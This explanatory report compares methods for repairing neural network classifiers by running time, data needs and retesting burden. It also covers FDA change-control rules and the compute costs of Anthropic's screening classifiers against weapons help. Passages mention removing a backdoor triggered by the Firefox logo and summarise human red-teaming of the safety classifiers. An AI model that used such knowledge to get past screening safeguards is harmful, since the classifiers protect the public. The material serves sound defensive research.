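You and colleagues timed the sixteen methods in their comparison on a machine with two graphics cards. Both layer-level methods finished the digit network in under 20 seconds. At the other extreme, Apricot took 227 hours on CIFAR-10, and Editable Training took 323 hours on CIFAR-10S. The table sets some of the running times against the approximate number of test images that each method corrected and broke:

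| Method | What it changes | Images | Running time | Errors corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUDD | Whole model | MNIST | 1 minute | 53 of 105 | 17 |
| Apricot | Whole model | MNIST | 13 h 46 min | 74 of 105 | 20 |
| VERE | Individual neurons | CIFAR-10 | 4 minutes | 4 of 689 | 3 |
| GenMuNN | Suspicious weights | CIFAR-10S | 52 h 17 min | 0 of 3,446 | 0 |
| Apricot | Whole model | CIFAR-10S | 147 h 1 min | 90 of 3,446 | 133 |
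| Editable Training | Whole model | CIFAR-10S | 323 hours | 1,257 of 3,446 | 1,239 |
| Arachne | Suspicious weights | ImageNet | 7 h 41 min | 24 of 7,075 | 28 |

HUDD corrected about half of the digit errors in a minute, and Apricot took nearly 14 hours to correct about 21 more. On CIFAR-10S, Apricot took over an hour and a half for each image it corrected.

A small change can also take a long time to find. GenMuNN ran for 52 hours on CIFAR-10S, testing mutations, and corrected no errors. I-REPAIR, which changes only selected weights, took more than 144 hours on ImageNet, while HUDD retrained the whole network in 12 hours. 3M-DNN took under a minute on each of four datasets, but on digits and CIFAR-10 accuracy did not change and no right answers became wrong, so it appears to have corrected no errors there.

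Apricot's longest run improved robustness somewhat in tests that included no adaptive attacks. After 227 hours on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 20.9%, about two-thirds lower than before, although accuracy fell slightly. The gain was similar on digits, but on faces the attack success rate rose.

The time provable repair takes depends heavily on how many inputs the developer lists. Sotoudeh and Thakur's linear program needs a separate table J for each input, with an entry for every combination of a weight and an output score. For a layer with 100,000 weights in a nine-class classifier, that would be 900,000 entries per photograph, or about 677 million for 752 photographs. When they repaired SqueezeNet on 400 photographs, computing these tables before running the solver took a significant part of the total time.

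Repair works less well on larger images. *SpecRepair* (2021) compares its method for repairing violations of a written specification with two others. On digits, the method succeeded in all 100 test cases, with a median accuracy of 96% after repair. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy after repair was 69.6%, and the other two methods also did worse than on digits. The paper attributes this to the larger input, which is 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image and 784 for a digit. CIFAR-10 is also harder to classify, so size may explain only part of the drop.

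### Data, labels and expert time

Yang and colleagues removed most of a backdoor with one image and a cleaned copy of it. It is hard to imagine a repair that needs less data. But someone first had to know that the Firefox logo was the trigger, and the running time of an edit doesn't include the time it takes to find that out. The fixes differ a great deal in what people have to supply:

| Fix | Data | Work for people |
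|---|---|---|
| PGD retraining | The labelled training images | Deciding which changes an attacker may make |
| Fine-tuning on known errors | The errors, ideally mixed with other training data | Labelling the errors |
| HUDD | About 30 new images per 100 errors | Labelling the new images |
| Defuse | Ten generated images per suspected group of errors | Five people label each image |
| Rank-one editing | One image with the artefact and a clean copy | Recognising the artefact and removing it from the image |
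| Rule-based retraining | Images labelled with concepts such as "octagonal" | Choosing the concepts and writing the rules |
| Provable repair | The inputs or regions to repair | Writing the specification |

At HUDD's rate, the gaze classifier's 5,371 errors would require roughly 1,600 new labels. Many people could do this tedious work, but finding a shortcut in medical images may require a dermatologist who knows what the picture should look like. Human attackers also need a lot of time. At their average speed, Redwood Research's contractors would take about 43 hours to find 100 new failures in the retrained classifier, even with their software tool.

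A written rule can supply labels with almost no effort, as the radiotherapy protocol did, but many tasks have no such rule. If a developer has neither a rule nor a diagnosis, ordinary retraining and PGD may be the only practical options, even though they use more computing.

Some repair methods need more than the network and its training data. According to You and colleagues, six of their sixteen methods, including Apricot, Arachne and INNER, need only these. HUDD, DeepRepair and three others also need extra images. NeuRecover needs earlier versions of the network, which the developer must have saved during training. DistrRep needs somebody to rank the possible mistakes by risk.

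Checking a repair can also take far more data than making it. An edit can be made from a single image, but to show with 95% confidence that a trigger now works less than 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 triggered images, and the trigger must fail on all of them (the 3/n rule).

### Testing after a small change

A specialist can read a three-number edit and check what it is meant to do, but that doesn't show what else it will change. Many inputs pass through the same unit, so changing a single number in one of the radiotherapy networks could break more than a thousand correct decisions. Tokui and colleagues point out that even a low rate of damage can outweigh a repair, because a working classifier has many more right answers than wrong ones. If a classifier is 95% accurate on 10,000 inputs, repairing 1% of its errors corrects five decisions, while breaking 1% of its right answers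 adds 95 new errors.

The number of tests depends on the claim the developer wants to make, not on how many weights the fix changed. To show with 95% confidence that a fix breaks fewer than one decision in 1,000, the developer needs to test about 3,000 random inputs and find no newly broken decisions.

A conservative edit can still reduce the work of testing in two ways. The developer can run the old and new versions on the same unlabelled inputs, and experts need to check only the answers that changed. An edit might change 20 answers in 10,000, whereas HUDD changed almost 500 of 5,000 on CIFAR-10. If the edit affects only the last layer, the developer can also store the output of the earlier layers and rerun just the last one. Neither shortcut works for security tests. The developer has to repeat the search for adaptive attacks, because the changed weights may have created a weakness that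 the previous search could not find.

### Changing a medical device

Rules for medical devices show what retesting involves in practice. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an AI device normally has to submit it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. If an earlier submission included a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA authorised, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in the plan without another review, as long as it follows the plan's methods and meets its performance targets.

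FDA's current advice is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. It came out on August 18, 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). In both versions, a plan has three parts: a description of the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

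FDA's 2024 version of the *Marketing Submission Recommendations* recommends that manufacturers plan, where applicable, to test the entire device after each modification and after all the modifications together. They should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, using test data kept apart from training. If a change fails to meet criteria set in advance and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the failure and leave the change out. These recommendations aren't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may have to file a new submission.

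Routine retraining fits this system better than targeted repair does. The FDA lists retraining on new data from the same patient population as an example of a change that a plan could cover. It also wants each planned change to be specific and to have its own test, and a manufacturer can't describe in advance how it will remove a shortcut that nobody has noticed. An urgent edit would therefore often fall outside the plan. FDA officials explained in *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the 2024 version, that plans are optional and that changes outside them may require a new submission. For an unexpected error, the paperwork and testing could easily cost more than finding the three numbers to change.

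Regulators are still developing the rules. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA intends to finalise separate guidance in its 2027 fiscal year on managing AI devices throughout their use. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of regulators has also finalised principles for countries that want to adopt change control plans.

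### Keeping a screening classifier up to date

A classifier needs repeated repair when people are trying to defeat it. Anthropic has built classifiers that screen conversations with its language models and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the first of these learned from artificial conversations, which a language model generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. When a new threat appears, developers can change the constitution and generate new training data. They still have to train and test the classifier, but they don't have to wait for people to collect and label thousands of real examples.

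Unlike a one-off repair, a screening classifier adds overhead to every conversation. The first system increased the computing needed to run the language model by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that reduced both figures substantially.

The first change replaced two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer, with a single classifier that read both together. In tests with human attackers, the old design had 2.2 times as many serious failures per attempt as the new one, but the new one cost about 50% more to run. The improvement is uncertain because the attackers found only two such failures in the new design, compared with 13 in the old one.

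The researchers then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it. This first stage sends suspicious conversations to the more accurate second stage instead of blocking them, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In their test, the first stage used about a third as much compute per conversation as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, 100 conversations take 33 units in the first stage and 10 in the second, compared with 100 units for running the accurate classifier on everything. With newer models and more efficient software as well, the compute needed fell by a factor of 5.4.

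Most of the remaining computing was in the first stage, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe, which uses numbers the language model has already calculated while writing its answer. The second stage combined another probe with a separate classifier. The final system used less than one-fortieth as much computing as the single classifier that read both sides of the conversation. If the 23% figure applied to the old design in these tests, the final system would add less than 1% to the computing for each conversation, but this is a rough estimate because the models differ.

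In a trial on live traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of conversations, or 500 per million, compared with 3,800 refusals per million at the first system's rate. Some of the flagged conversations may have been harmful, so the final system would wrongly block at most 0.05% of harmless ones.

People still spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system to test it, or over 40 weeks of full-time work for one person. None of them found a single approach that produced detailed answers to all eight test questions. Cutting the computing by a factor of 40 did not reduce this work, and a developer who changes the classifier substantially has to consider repeating it.

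### Many repairs in a row

There is much less evidence about what happens when a developer edits the same classifier repeatedly. You et al. applied each method to the original networks, not to networks that had already been repaired. They found that Apricot and HybridRepair corrected largely different errors, which suggests that a combination might correct more than either alone, but they say it is an open question how to combine methods effectively.

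The algebra of rank-one editing shows one way for a sequence to go wrong. In the earlier two-input example, the developer edited a layer so that the key (0, 1) produced (1, 0). As a side effect, the key (0.6, 0.8) changed from producing itself to producing (1.4, 0). Suppose the developer now repairs that side effect with a second edit of the same kind, again with C as the identity:

1. The required change is (0.6, 0.8) − (1.4, 0) = (−0.8, 0.8).
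2. The second edit adds this change times the row (0.6, 0.8) to the layer's table, whose rows become (0.52, 0.36) and (0.48, 0.64).
3. The key (0.6, 0.8) produces itself again, as intended.
4. The key (0, 1) now produces (0.36, 0.64) instead of (1, 0), so the second edit has undone most of the first.

Solving for both requirements together would satisfy them, but the key (1, 0) would then produce about (−0.33, 1.33). Real layers have far more dimensions, so two edits needn't interfere with each other this badly, but the chance that some pair of keys overlaps still grows with the number of edits.

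Small losses can also accumulate when fixes don't collide. Fix B in the opening example broke 5 decisions in 10,000. If a developer applied 20 such fixes and each broke different decisions, the classifier would have 100 new errors, or 1% of all inputs. Comparing each version with the previous one would show only five new errors each time. Comparing each version with the original as well, as the FDA recommends, would show the whole loss. The FDA's impact assessment also covers how one modification affects another.

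Repairing the errors together avoids the problem of order but makes each repair harder. *SpecRepair* succeeded with 10 digit errors at once, and with 25 at once in three of four cases, while a competing method failed whenever it received more than one. Retraining handles long lists of errors more easily. A developer can use a quick edit to stop an urgent error, save the example with its correct label, and include it in the next full training run. The new network then starts without the accumulated edits, but it needs another complete round of tests.
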